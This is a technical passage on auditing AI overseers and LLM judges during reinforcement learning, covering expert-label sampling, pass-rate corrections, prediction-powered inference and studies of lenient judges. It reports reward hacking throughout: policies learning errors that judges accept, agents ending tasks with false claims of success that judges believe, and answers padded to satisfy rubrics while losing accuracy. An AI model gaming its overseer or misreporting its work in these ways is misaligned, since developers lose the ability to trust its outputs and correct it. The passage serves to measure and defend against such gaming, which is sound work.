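### Planted errors and the errors that training selects

A tester plants errors that the tester can think of, while training selects errors that the overseer accepts. A simple calculation shows how fast that selection can raise the false-pass rate. Let the policy produce bad answers of various kinds, each with its own chance of passing, and suppose that the developer trains it to imitate only the answers that passed. (Wu and colleagues used a similar method, in which a model imitates the best-scoring of 64 attempts.) Kinds that pass more often then make up a larger part of the bad answers, and the false-pass rate after one round is

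new f = f + V / f

where V is the variance, across bad answers, in the chance of passing. In the earlier example of plain errors that pass 5% of the time and well-hidden ones that pass 85%, f starts at 0.10 and V is 0.0375, so one round of imitation takes f to 0.475. A second round takes it to 0.81. If all the bad answers had passed 10% of the time, V would be zero and f would stay where it was. A real policy would change more slowly and would also learn to give more good answers, but two overseers with the same average on planted errors can clearly have very different prospects. A developer should look at the spread between kinds of error, and at the worst kinds in particular.

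In two experiments by Fluri and colleagues, searching for failures found more of them than random testing did. Using a genetic algorithm to search for contradictions, instead of choosing chess positions at random, found up to nine times as many large contradictions. They also tested a model that predicts whether a court case involves a human-rights violation. Paraphrasing a random fact of the case rarely changed the prediction, but paraphrasing the fact the model weighted most reversed half of its "no violation" predictions. Wu and colleagues designed all their changes by hand, without reference to any particular reward model, and expect that changes learned by targeting one would do more damage.

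Grouping errors into families also hides some of the danger. Lyu and colleagues found that the acceptance rate of a specific planted string could differ from its family's average by as much as 67 percentage points. A developer who tests a handful of "confident claims of correctness" may get a low average and miss the one phrase that the overseer nearly always accepts, which training will reinforce if the policy ever produces it.

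However, a policy starts training from what it already does, and in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, a measurement taken before training correctly identified the first flaw in nearly every run where exploitation occurred. Probes are therefore much more informative when the developer draws the errors from the policy's own samples than when someone invents them. A careful person can also plant an error that is harder to find than anything a current policy would produce, such as a false lemma in the middle of a long proof. This takes an expert's time, but the expert can reuse the proof for every new version of the overseer.

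Neither approach tests for errors that no one has listed. Lyu and colleagues say that larger policies may find patterns outside their 14 families. The gap is wider with an extrapolated overseer, because the most important answers have flaws that ordinary testers cannot see. An overseer that works as a human simulator would reject every planted error that people understand but could still accept errors that they don't. To find out whether it does, someone who can recognize such flaws has to judge a sample of the policy's actual answers.

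## Auditing the overseer with a small sample of expert labels

In an audit, experts judge some of the policy's answers, and the developer compares their verdicts with the overseer's. The experts' verdicts are *held-out expert labels*, meaning the developer never trains the overseer or the policy on them. These labels are expensive, so one audit may have only a couple of hundred, and the developer has to choose which answers the experts will judge. With an extrapolated overseer, the audit can cover only questions that an available expert can judge.

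### Choosing which answers to label

Suppose that in a week of training, the policy gives 100,000 answers and the overseer accepts 80,000. The simplest audit has experts check 100 of the accepted answers, drawn at random. If 21 are bad, then about 21% of all accepted answers are bad, which is what someone using those answers would want to know. But this audit can't determine the false-pass rate f, the share of all bad answers that the overseer accepts, because it doesn't measure how many rejected answers were bad. If all 20,000 rejected answers were bad, f would be about 46%, and if they were all good, it would be 100%.

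This kind of audit barely detects leniency when the policy is very good. If 98% of the policy's answers are good, an overseer that accepts everything passes only about two bad answers in every 100, so it looks reliable until the policy changes.

The developer therefore needs labels on rejected answers too. Say that experts label 100 of those and find 35 good. Each label on an accepted answer stands for 800 answers and each label on a rejected answer stands for 200, which gives these estimates for the whole week:

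| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 63,200 | 16,800 | 80,000 |
| Rejected | 7,000 | 13,000 | 20,000 |
| All answers | 70,200 | 29,800 | 100,000 |

About 70% of the answers are good. The true-pass rate s is 63,200/70,200, or 90%, and the false-pass rate f is 16,800/29,800, or 56%. With samples this small, the 95% interval for f runs from about 46% to 66%.

A random sample of accepted answers may contain few of the highest-scoring ones, which matter most. Many overseers give a score, such as the probability that an answer is good, and a developer may use that score as the reward. Training then moves the policy towards the highest-scoring answers. Some of these score highly because they are good and others because the overseer overrates them, so errors can be more common among them.

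The developer can oversample the top-scoring answers. Of the 100 labels for accepted answers, half might go to the top-scoring tenth (8,000 answers) and half to the other 72,000. If experts find 24 bad answers in the top group and 9 in the rest, the raw rate of 33% is too high because top-scoring answers are overrepresented in the sample. To correct this, the developer weights each label by one divided by the answer's probability of being sampled. A label from the top tenth then counts for 160 answers and a label from the rest for 1,440. The estimate is 24 × 160 + 9 × 1,440 = 16,800 bad answers out of 80,000, which is 21% again.

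Oversampling the top-scoring tenth of answers makes the overall estimate less precise, with a margin of about ±10 percentage points compared with ±8 for a random sample of 100. But it reduces the margin for the top tenth from around ±31 points to ±14, because a random sample would include only about ten of those answers. This is usually a good tradeoff during training, since the policy is likely to give more of the top-scoring answers.

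The weights are valid only if every answer had some chance of selection and the developer fixed those chances in advance. An expert who swaps a tedious answer for a more interesting one breaks this condition.

Another option is to oversample answers on which several judges disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) suggests directing human effort to these answers, but all 14 language-model judges in its study missed more than a quarter of the bad items. An audit limited to disagreements would never sample an answer that every judge accepts, so some labels should always go to a random sample.

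### Blinding, double labelling and disagreement

The experts should not see the overseer's verdict or its reasons, because an explanation that makes a bad answer look acceptable could persuade them too. They should receive accepted and rejected answers shuffled together, without scores or any sign of which came from an oversampled group.

The developer should also compare the labels with the verdicts the overseer gave in training, because it may give different verdicts if asked again at audit time. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for models that judge whether an AI agent completed a task on a computer. When the same judges were run twice on the same records with some randomness in their output, between 6% and 9% of the verdicts changed.

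Experts also make mistakes, and these matter most when bad answers are rare. If 2% of the answers the overseer passed are bad, and an expert catches them all but wrongly fails 5% of the good ones, the measured rate of bad answers will be about 7%. A second, independent label on each answer helps find these mistakes. Two experts who each err 5% of the time, independently, will disagree on 9.5% of answers (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), so their rate of disagreement can be used to estimate how often they err. The estimate will be too low if they tend to make the same mistakes. Sending only the answers marked bad to a second expert costs less, but it removes false alarms while leaving missed errors in place, so the overseer looks better than it is.

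Sun and colleagues gave every record to three annotators, who read all of its screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Their verdict was final if they all agreed; otherwise, two senior reviewers examined the record together and decided without a vote. Under a strict written standard, the annotators failed any answer that the agent never obtained or verified on the computer, even if it was right. The judges' instructions included the same rule. Without a shared rule, auditors can mistake a difference of definition for leniency. Labeling the 1,019 records took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes each.

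Some disputes will remain, so the developer can report a range by counting all the disputed answers first as good and then as bad. If the experts agree that 12 of 100 accepted answers are bad and can't settle another 6, the observed share of bad answers is between 12% and 18%, before allowing for sampling error.

### Reading the counts

If experts find no bad answers in a random sample of 100 passes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of bad passes is about 3%. If a share x of all passes were bad, the chance of drawing 100 good ones would be (1 − x)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when x is about 3%. To lower the limit to 1%, the developer needs about 300 labels with no bad answers among them, and for 0.1% about 3,000. A small audit can therefore support the claim that an overseer is good enough for a writing aid, but not the claim that at most one pass in a thousand is bad.

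If experts find 12 bad answers among 100 that the overseer passed, the 95% interval for the true rate of bad answers among passes is roughly 7% to 20% (by Wilson's method, which works well for small counts). If the highest acceptable rate is 10%, this audit can't establish whether the true rate is above or below it. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many labels.

Estimating f is harder still, because only bad answers can be used to measure it. A developer needs about 138 bad answers to measure an f near 10% to within 5 percentage points. About 7.5% of the items in Jain and colleagues' data were bad, so finding 138 at that rate would take more than 1,800 random labels. Sampling by verdict reduces this number if the answers the overseer rejects are more likely to be bad than those it accepts, but it can't help much if the overseer accepts nearly everything.

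### Correcting the pass rate

The overseer judges far more answers than the experts do, so the developer knows the pass rate P almost exactly. If s and f are also known, rearranging the earlier formula P = qs + (1 − q)f gives the share of good answers:

q = (P − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen introduced this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The uncorrected pass rate overstates q for weaker policies, where q is below f / (f + 1 − s), and understates it for stronger policies, where q is above that point. For a judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the crossover is at 75%.

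The three inputs are themselves estimates, and their errors combine. If P comes from n verdicts, f from m₀ bad answers and s from m₁ good ones, the 95% margin on q is approximately

1.96 × √[ P(1 − P)/n + (1 − q)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + q² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)

For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate s and f, and about two of each to the counts used to estimate P. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly. In simulations with s = 0.9, f = 0.3, 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, these intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every value of q. Intervals around the uncorrected pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few values of q.

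The formula also indicates how to divide the labels. When the judge's error rates are low, the shortest interval for q comes from a ratio of

m₀ / m₁ ≈ ((1 − P) / P) × √( f / (1 − s) )

With P = 0.8, f = 0.3 and s = 0.9, this would put about 60 of 200 labels on bad answers and 140 on good ones. A pilot of ten bad and ten good answers can supply the rough values. This division is best for estimating q, but a developer who is mainly worried about leniency needs f more than q and should label more bad answers than this.

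### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

If experts label a random sample of answers, the share they call good is already an estimate of q, so the correction may not be worth making. Lee and colleagues compared estimates from human labels alone with corrected estimates on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. The human labels alone were more precise for all seven judges they tested. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the corrected estimate was more precise with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They show that, for a judge with equal error rates on good and bad answers, the corrected estimate can be more precise only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time.

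*Prediction-powered inference* is a different way to combine the two kinds of verdict. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average of the cheap predictions and subtract the average amount by which those predictions are too high, measured on the labelled sample. Applied to an overseer, this is

estimate of q = (pass rate on all answers) − (pass rate on the labelled answers − share of them that experts call good)

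Suppose experts label 200 answers drawn at random from the 100,000 in the week with P = 0.8. The overseer passed 34 that the experts call bad and rejected 14 that they call good, so it passed 20 too many, or 10% of the sample. The estimated share of good answers is therefore 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. This estimate is unbiased even when the overseer is inaccurate, but its margin of error is ±6.6 points, slightly worse than the ±6.4 from the expert labels alone, because an overseer this inaccurate adds more noise than information.

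*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the overseer's contribution a weight calculated from the data. A weight of zero gives the estimate from the experts' labels alone, and a weight of one gives the original estimate. The result is essentially never worse than either. In this example the best weight is about 0.43, which reduces the margin to ±5.9.

The next table applies the methods to the four states of a training run described earlier, all with 200 random labels and a practically unlimited number of verdicts. The margins are in percentage points.

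| State of the run | q | s | f | Expert labels alone | Corrected pass rate | Tuned prediction-powered inference | Labels the tuned estimate is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | ±6.9 | ±5.2 | ±4.2 | 556 |
| Only the answers improved | 0.875 | 0.9 | 0.1 | ±4.6 | ±5.2 | ±3.4 | 356 |
| Some of each | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.57 | ±6.4 | ±15.5 | ±5.9 | 234 |
| Only the false-pass rate rose | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | ±6.9 | ±26.8 | ±6.7 | 213 |

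The last column is 200 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the overseer's verdicts and the experts'. Before training, adding the overseer's verdicts makes each expert label as informative as almost three would be alone. Once the overseer is lenient, its verdicts add almost no information, so a developer who plans an audit assuming they will reduce the number of labels needed will have too few in the case that matters most. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of labels needed to detect an effect of a given size, which reduce to the ordinary formulas when the predictions are uninformative. A cautious developer would plan to collect the number of labels the ordinary formulas give.

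Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives. In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the savings were usually smaller, and they exceeded half only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. An extrapolated overseer is supposed to be better than the policy, but a developer can't assume this in an audit meant to test it.

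Dorner and colleagues also explain why high agreement with experts is weak evidence. An overseer that agrees with experts 90% of the time can overstate or understate q by as much as 10 points. If half of the answers are good, s = 1 and f = 0.2 give 90% agreement and a pass rate of 60%, while s = 0.8 and f = 0 give the same agreement and a pass rate of 40%. An overseer that usually agrees with experts can even reverse a ranking. When the researchers used GPT-4's answers, 84% of them correct, as the answer key for MMLU, artificially improved versions of Claude Sonnet ranked in the reverse of their true order, because every correction on a question that GPT-4 had got wrong counted against the better version.

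*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the predictions must be independent of the labelled data, so the audit labels must be held out of the overseer's training. If the overseer has trained on these labels and memorized them, it will agree with the experts on every labelled answer. The estimated error will then be zero, and the correction will leave the pass rate unchanged.

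### When the error rates are out of date

The worst mistake in an audit is to combine a current pass rate with error rates from an earlier policy. Take the last row of the table above, where P is 0.8 and f has risen to 0.7. With the s and f measured before training, the formula gives

q = (0.8 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.875

With the current f, it gives

q = (0.8 − 0.7) / (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.5

If the old error rates were estimated from 100 good and 100 bad answers, the 95% interval around the wrong estimate runs from about 81% to 94%. The estimate is precise but off by more than 37 points, and the developer can't detect the error from the calculation alone.

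Lee and colleagues claim that the formula is robust to one kind of change between the labelled data and the new data, a change in the share of good answers. If the policy has improved and the overseer treats good and bad answers as before, the formula still gives the correct 87.5% with the old error rates, whereas prediction-powered inference with old labels would give 80%. But the formula assumes that the judge's chance of passing an answer depends only on whether the answer is good, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or type of question could break this assumption. Training breaks the assumption whenever it replaces plain errors with hidden ones. Both methods then overestimate the share of good answers if they use old labels. When the true share is 50%, the formula gives 87.5% and prediction-powered inference gives 80%.

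A partial remedy is to estimate s and f separately for different kinds of answer, such as short and long ones, and then combine the results. Lee and colleagues suggest this, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its estimator for judges whose quality varies across the range of outputs. This remedy works for features that a program can measure, but not for how well an error is hidden, because nobody can sort answers that way without first finding the errors.

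Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much mismatched error rates distort estimates on real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from the MMLU-Pro exam, and other models judged the answers. A developer can treat the two models as two versions of one policy. Fiedler estimated the gap in accuracy between them in several ways, including the correction formula with shared error rates and the same formula with separate error rates for each model.

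On biology questions with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points lower, and the formula with shared error rates put it 33 points lower, with an interval from 19 to 49 points lower. The correction therefore made the error much larger, and its interval excluded the true gap. The judge was much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers (s − f = 0.38) than in Gemma's (0.09). With separate error rates, the estimated gap was close to zero, but the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points lower to 53 points higher. Tuned prediction-powered inference on each model's own labels got the direction right, putting Gemma 14.9 points higher, but its interval also excluded the true gap.

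Much of this happens because the formula divides by s − f, which statisticians call Youden's J. If f is 5 points higher than the developer thinks and half of the answers are good, the estimate of q is off by about 3 points when s − f is 0.8 and by more than 12 when it is 0.2. Fiedler recommends reporting s, f and s − f with intervals, stating which model's answers were labeled, and checking whether s − f differs between the models. Sharing a correction can be unsafe even when the models have similar values of s − f. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction gave a confident estimate of a 9-point gap when the true gap was 0.3.

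For an overseer in training, the safest course is to label fresh answers from the current policy at each audit. This uses up expert labels, and planning for multiple audits is a separate problem.

### Lenient judges in practice

The judges that researchers have audited are language models following instructions, not extrapolated overseers. Sun and colleagues tested 27 of them on their 1,019 records of computer use, 57% of which were failures. They also report results for a harder subset of 284 records, drawn mostly from those that had split the annotators. Most of the judges fell into what the researchers call a lenient cluster, with a high true-pass rate and poor detection of failures. These five cover the range:

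| Judge | s, all records | f, all records | s, hard records | f, hard records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 11% | 70% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 13% | 48% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 20% | 91% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 31% | 91% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 54% | 99% | 98% |

On the hard records, Haiku and Sonnet have almost the same accuracy (59.5% and 59.2%), but Sonnet accepts over half of the failures and Haiku about a third. A developer comparing only their accuracy would miss this difference. Qwen3-VL-30B passes good and bad hard records at almost the same rate, so s − f is close to zero and no correction could recover q from its verdicts.

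Across all the judges, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest. This is partly because the records contained more failures than successes, but the lenient judges also had high false-pass rates. In about two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a task that the agent had not finished, often after the agent had ended by claiming success. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's written thoughts and actions from the record, 22.7% of the verdicts changed, compared with 5% to 7% when they changed which screenshots the judge saw. The judges relied mainly on the agent's own account of its work, which is also the part of a record that a policy can most easily learn to embellish.

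The study did not train any policy against these judges, and the hard records are a selected group, so the right-hand columns are not a forecast of f in training. They do show how far f can move when only the answers change. Judging the full set once with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, while the best judge that cost under $3 was right on only 57% of the hard records. A training run needs millions of verdicts, so developers will be drawn to the cheaper judges, most of which are lenient. Sun and colleagues trained their own cheap judge, with 35 billion parameters, to reject false claims of success. This brought f down to 14% on the full set, with s at 85%.

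### Voting, vetoes and regression

The judges in Jain and colleagues' study were even more lenient. They checked feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen language models, released up to 2025, wrote the feedback, the same 14 judged all of it, and people labelled the feedback from six of them. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so their f was above 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also had the lowest true-pass rate, 83.8%. Overall accuracy was a poor measure of this leniency because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

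The researchers then tried to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. They measured each method by its largest error across the models with human labels:

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, with about 10% of verdicts missing | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing most missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Veto by any four of the 14 judges, after repair | 2.8 |
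| Regression anchored to human labels for five models | 1.2 |

The two largest errors were underestimates, so leniency did not cause them. The worst single judge's 17.6-point error was on Qwen Coder Plus, whose feedback was 92.8% valid, so an overestimate could not have exceeded 7.2 points. The other error, 14.8 points, was also too large to be an overestimate for any of the six models. The majority vote counted feedback as invalid unless eight judges accepted it, so missing verdicts lowered its estimates.

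The veto rule marks feedback as invalid if at least four judges reject it. Missing verdicts barely affect it, and it raised the detection of invalid feedback from 19.2% under majority voting to 30.9%, which still leaves f at about 69%. The rule estimates the overall share of valid feedback well because its errors cancel. If 93% of the feedback is valid, the rule wrongly rejects about 4% of all items and wrongly accepts about 5%, so its estimate is within one percentage point of the true share. That is accurate enough for comparing models, but as a training reward, the rule would pass more than two-thirds of the policy's bad answers.

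The regression uses the same equation as the corrected pass rate, with a separate q for each writer and a separate s and f for each judge. Jain and colleagues fit these 42 unknowns to the 196 observed pass rates while penalizing departures from the human labels. Without any human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one writer, the method matched the best voting rule. With labels for five, its error on the sixth was 1.2 points, averaged over the six choices of which writer to leave out. The fit assumes that each judge's s and f stay the same from one writer to the next. This held well enough for these six models on one task, but the same assumption failed in Fiedler's biology example, and it has many more chances to fail when a policy is being trained.

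Regression also doesn't change the individual verdicts. It can show a developer that an overseer is passing three-quarters of the bad answers, but the policy will keep being rewarded for those answers until the developer changes the overseer. Voting does change the verdicts, though adding judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. In the *OSReward* tests, a majority vote among the top three judges was only about a point more accurate than the best judge alone, even though at least one judge in the pool had the right verdict for 99% of the records.

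## Reading a rising pass rate during training

Experts can audit a run only now and then, but a developer can read the pass rate P at every training step. P usually rises, because training rewards whatever passes. If the overseer's true-pass rate s stays the same, the rise has two parts:

change in P = (s − f) × (change in q) + (1 − final q) × (change in f)

The first part of the increase is learning, where more of the answers are good, and the second is leniency, where more of the bad answers pass. In the earlier example, the pass rate P rose from 0.5 to 0.8. All 30 percentage points came from learning when only the answers improved, and from leniency when only the false-pass rate rose. In the mixed case, 16 points came from learning and 14 from leniency. More verdicts from the same overseer would not distinguish these cases, because they would only make the estimate of P more precise.

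What separates the two parts is a second verdict on the same answers, from a reliable judge that plays no part in the reward. The developer can then split the pass rate into good answers that passed (qs) and bad answers that passed ((1 − q)f):

| State of the run | P | Good answers that passed | Bad answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Later: only the answers improved | 80% | 79% | 1% |
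| Later: some of each | 80% | 63% | 17% |
| Later: only the false-pass rate rose | 80% | 45% | 35% |

Experts would be the best second judge, but few developers could afford to have them grade hundreds of answers every 20 or 25 steps. Researchers mostly use a *reference panel* instead, which is one or more stronger AI judges whose verdicts replace expert labels and are never used to compute the reward. In all the experiments below, the reward comes from an ordinary language model or a test suite, not an extrapolated overseer.

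### Proxy and gold curves

The standard account comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who tracked two scores while optimizing against a learned reward model. They optimized the *proxy* score and used the *gold* score to represent true quality. As optimization continued, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with language-model judges.

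Their judges score each answer against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for that question, such as "states the usual age range". The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met. The pass rates in these experiments are therefore shares of criteria, not of whole answers.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered questions from a separate benchmark, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. They recorded Sonnet's score (the gold score), the gap between the two judges' scores, the share of criteria that only the training judge accepted, and the reward on the training questions. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much per token, so they did not train against it.

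With the largest model on medical questions, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 points to 44. On science questions, the gold score fell by more than 21 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600.

The researchers also tried a remedy, which is to leave a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at each step, so that the policy can't count on any one of them. This gave them several policies with nearly equal pass rates under the same training judge. These are the science results for the largest model at step 600:

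| Training method | Criteria the training judge accepts | Criteria the gold judge accepts | Accepted only by the training judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 89.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |
| About 30% of criteria left out | 88.3% | 51.5% | 36.4% |
| About 50% of criteria left out | 88.3% | 53.4% | 34.7% |

A developer who saw only the first column would choose the policy that the gold judge ranks last. Each method was run only once, so the differences between methods are less certain than the size of the gap, which is large for all three.

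### What diverging curves can prove

Yang and colleagues rely on the gold and proxy curves separating over time rather than on the size of the gap, which may only mean that the gold judge is stricter. They argue that a judge's fixed bias shifts its curve by a constant, so it cannot make the gold curve fall while the proxy curve rises.

The argument needs some care about what "fixed" means. Suppose that each judge's true-pass and false-pass rates never change and that each judge accepts good work more often than bad. The earlier formula for the pass rate can be rearranged as

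P = f + q(s − f)

This rises and falls with q for both judges. So if one curve goes up while the other goes down, at least one judge's error rates must have changed, and the claim is right to that extent.

A gap that widens while both curves rise does not show that the training judge has become more lenient. Suppose the training judge has s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and a stricter gold judge has s = 0.6 and f = 0.1. If q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the training judge's pass rate rises from 50% to 74% and the gold judge's from 35% to 50%. The gap grows from 15 to 24 points, although neither judge has changed and the whole rise comes from learning.

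A more serious problem is that the gold judge's error rates can change as the answers change, just as a frozen overseer's can. For example, a gold judge might score every long answer 20 points too low. If training raises the true score from 40% to 46% but also raises the share of long answers from 10% to 90%, the gold score falls from 38% to 28% even though quality has improved. The judge's bias against long answers stays the same, but it affects far more answers by the end of training.

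Something like this could have happened in the science run, where every late answer from the policy trained on the full rubric reached the length limit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions "survive a constant judge bias but not a distribution-dependent one". A real decline is still the likelier explanation, at least in science, because the late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and the gains from leaving criteria out were largest on criteria that asked for substance, such as comparisons and limitations.

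Expert labels from two checkpoints could test this directly. If experts graded 100 randomly chosen criteria at the gold curve's peak and another 100 at the end of the run, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±13 points, small enough to confirm a fall of 21 points. The medical decline was only about 3 points, so confirming it would take around 1,800 labels at each checkpoint. The medical peak is also the best of about 30 evaluations, so chance may have inflated it and made the later decline look larger than it was.

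### What share of the new credit is false

The gap between two curves includes errors that the training judge was already making before training began. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolate what training adds. They compare the policy's answers at checkpoints 25 steps apart and look only at *newly credited* criteria, which the training judge accepts now but did not accept at the previous checkpoint. Their reference panel consists of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and a credit counts as incorrect if all three reject it:

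exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

The rate ranges from zero, when each new credit has at least one supporter on the panel, to one, when the panel unanimously rejects them all.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. The runs differed only in the prompts and the training judge, which was either a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They measured exploitation on 300 held-out prompts in each field:

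| Run | Training judge's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak medical judge looked fairly good before training. It agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria, and it accepted a criterion that the panel's majority rejected in only about 10% of all cases. By the end of training, the panel rejected almost two-thirds of the new credit. Agreement before training covers everything the policy writes, while the exploitation rate covers only the credit that the policy has started to earn.

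Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. They scored higher with the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. The 7-billion-parameter runs showed a similar pattern on HealthBench, an outside benchmark with rubrics written by physicians and grading by GPT-4.1. The policy trained under the weak medical judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained under the strong judge kept essentially all of its gain.

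The exploitation rate is the share of new passes that are incorrect, so it differs from the false-pass rate f, which is the share of bad work that passes. It can rise even when the amount of false credit doesn't. If a policy gains 100 correct credits and 40 incorrect ones between two checkpoints, the rate is 29%. If it later gains 20 correct credits and 40 incorrect ones, the rate is 67%, because real learning has slowed and false credit has not. A developer should therefore plot the counts beside the rate. In these runs, the weak judge gave roughly seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one.

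Mahmoud and colleagues also used language models to describe 53,447 incorrect credits and classify them by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it treated something unstated as if the answer had said it, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or merely the right topic. These proportions barely changed during training and were similar for both judges. At this coarse level, the policy was producing more of the kinds of error that the judge had missed from the start, rather than moving from obvious tricks to subtle ones. A developer who only watches for new kinds of trick could therefore miss the increase.

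### Why a panel is not an expert

The researchers call their exploitation rates lower bounds because they don't count a credit as exploitation if any panel member accepts it. That would be true if the panel's unanimous rejections were always right, but a comparison with experts gives reason to doubt that they are. Medical and science experts marked criteria as pass or fail on 200 prompts, and the researchers scored each judge with macro-F1, which averages how well the judge matches the experts on passes and on fails, with 100 being a perfect match.

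| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel's unanimous rejections | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel scores clearly higher than the weak judge but almost the same as the strong one, so these scores give little reason to assume that the panel is right when it disagrees with the strong judge. The 15% to 28% of new credit that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs could include many panel errors. The rise under the weak judge is more convincing, because the panel has a real advantage over that judge and HealthBench also showed a decline. However, the experts marked answers written by older GPT-4 models. Nobody has compared this panel with experts on answers from a policy trained against a judge for hundreds of steps.

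The panel's three members may also share mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) estimated the correlation between errors, ρ, in majority votes on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which the worse one often looks better. ρ is 0 if the votes err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. It was between 0.94 and 0.97 for repeated votes by one Qwen3 judge, and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

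Correlated errors also make unanimous verdicts less reliable. If three judges each wrongly reject 10% of the criteria that an answer meets, and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly reject the same criterion 0.1% of the time. Under these researchers' beta-binomial model of correlated votes, that rate rises to 1.9% if ρ is 0.3 and 6.1% if ρ is 0.7. At ρ = 0.7, if 900 of 1,000 new credits are correct, the panel would wrongly reject about 55 of them, adding more than five points to the measured exploitation rate.

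Those correlations come from one model voting repeatedly. A panel of models from three companies should do better, but it is unclear by how much. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, but the study reports no correlation for them. In the rubric experiments, each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, which could mean that all three are accurate or that they share their mistakes.

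Shared errors can also hide leniency. If the training judge and the panel both miss a certain kind of flaw, answers with that flaw pass both, and the exploitation rate stays at zero while the policy learns to produce the flaw. The unanimity rule makes this more likely, because only one of the three panel judges has to miss the flaw.

### A better judge asking the same incomplete question

Mahmoud and colleagues found that a pass rate can also mislead in a way that no comparison under the same rubric can detect. In the medical run with the strong judge, they had the panel of three models compare answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

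On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without the rubric scored the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. This is probably because about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depended on avoiding faults or on checking whether a claim was true. Long answers that mention everything do well under such a rubric even if several of their claims are false.

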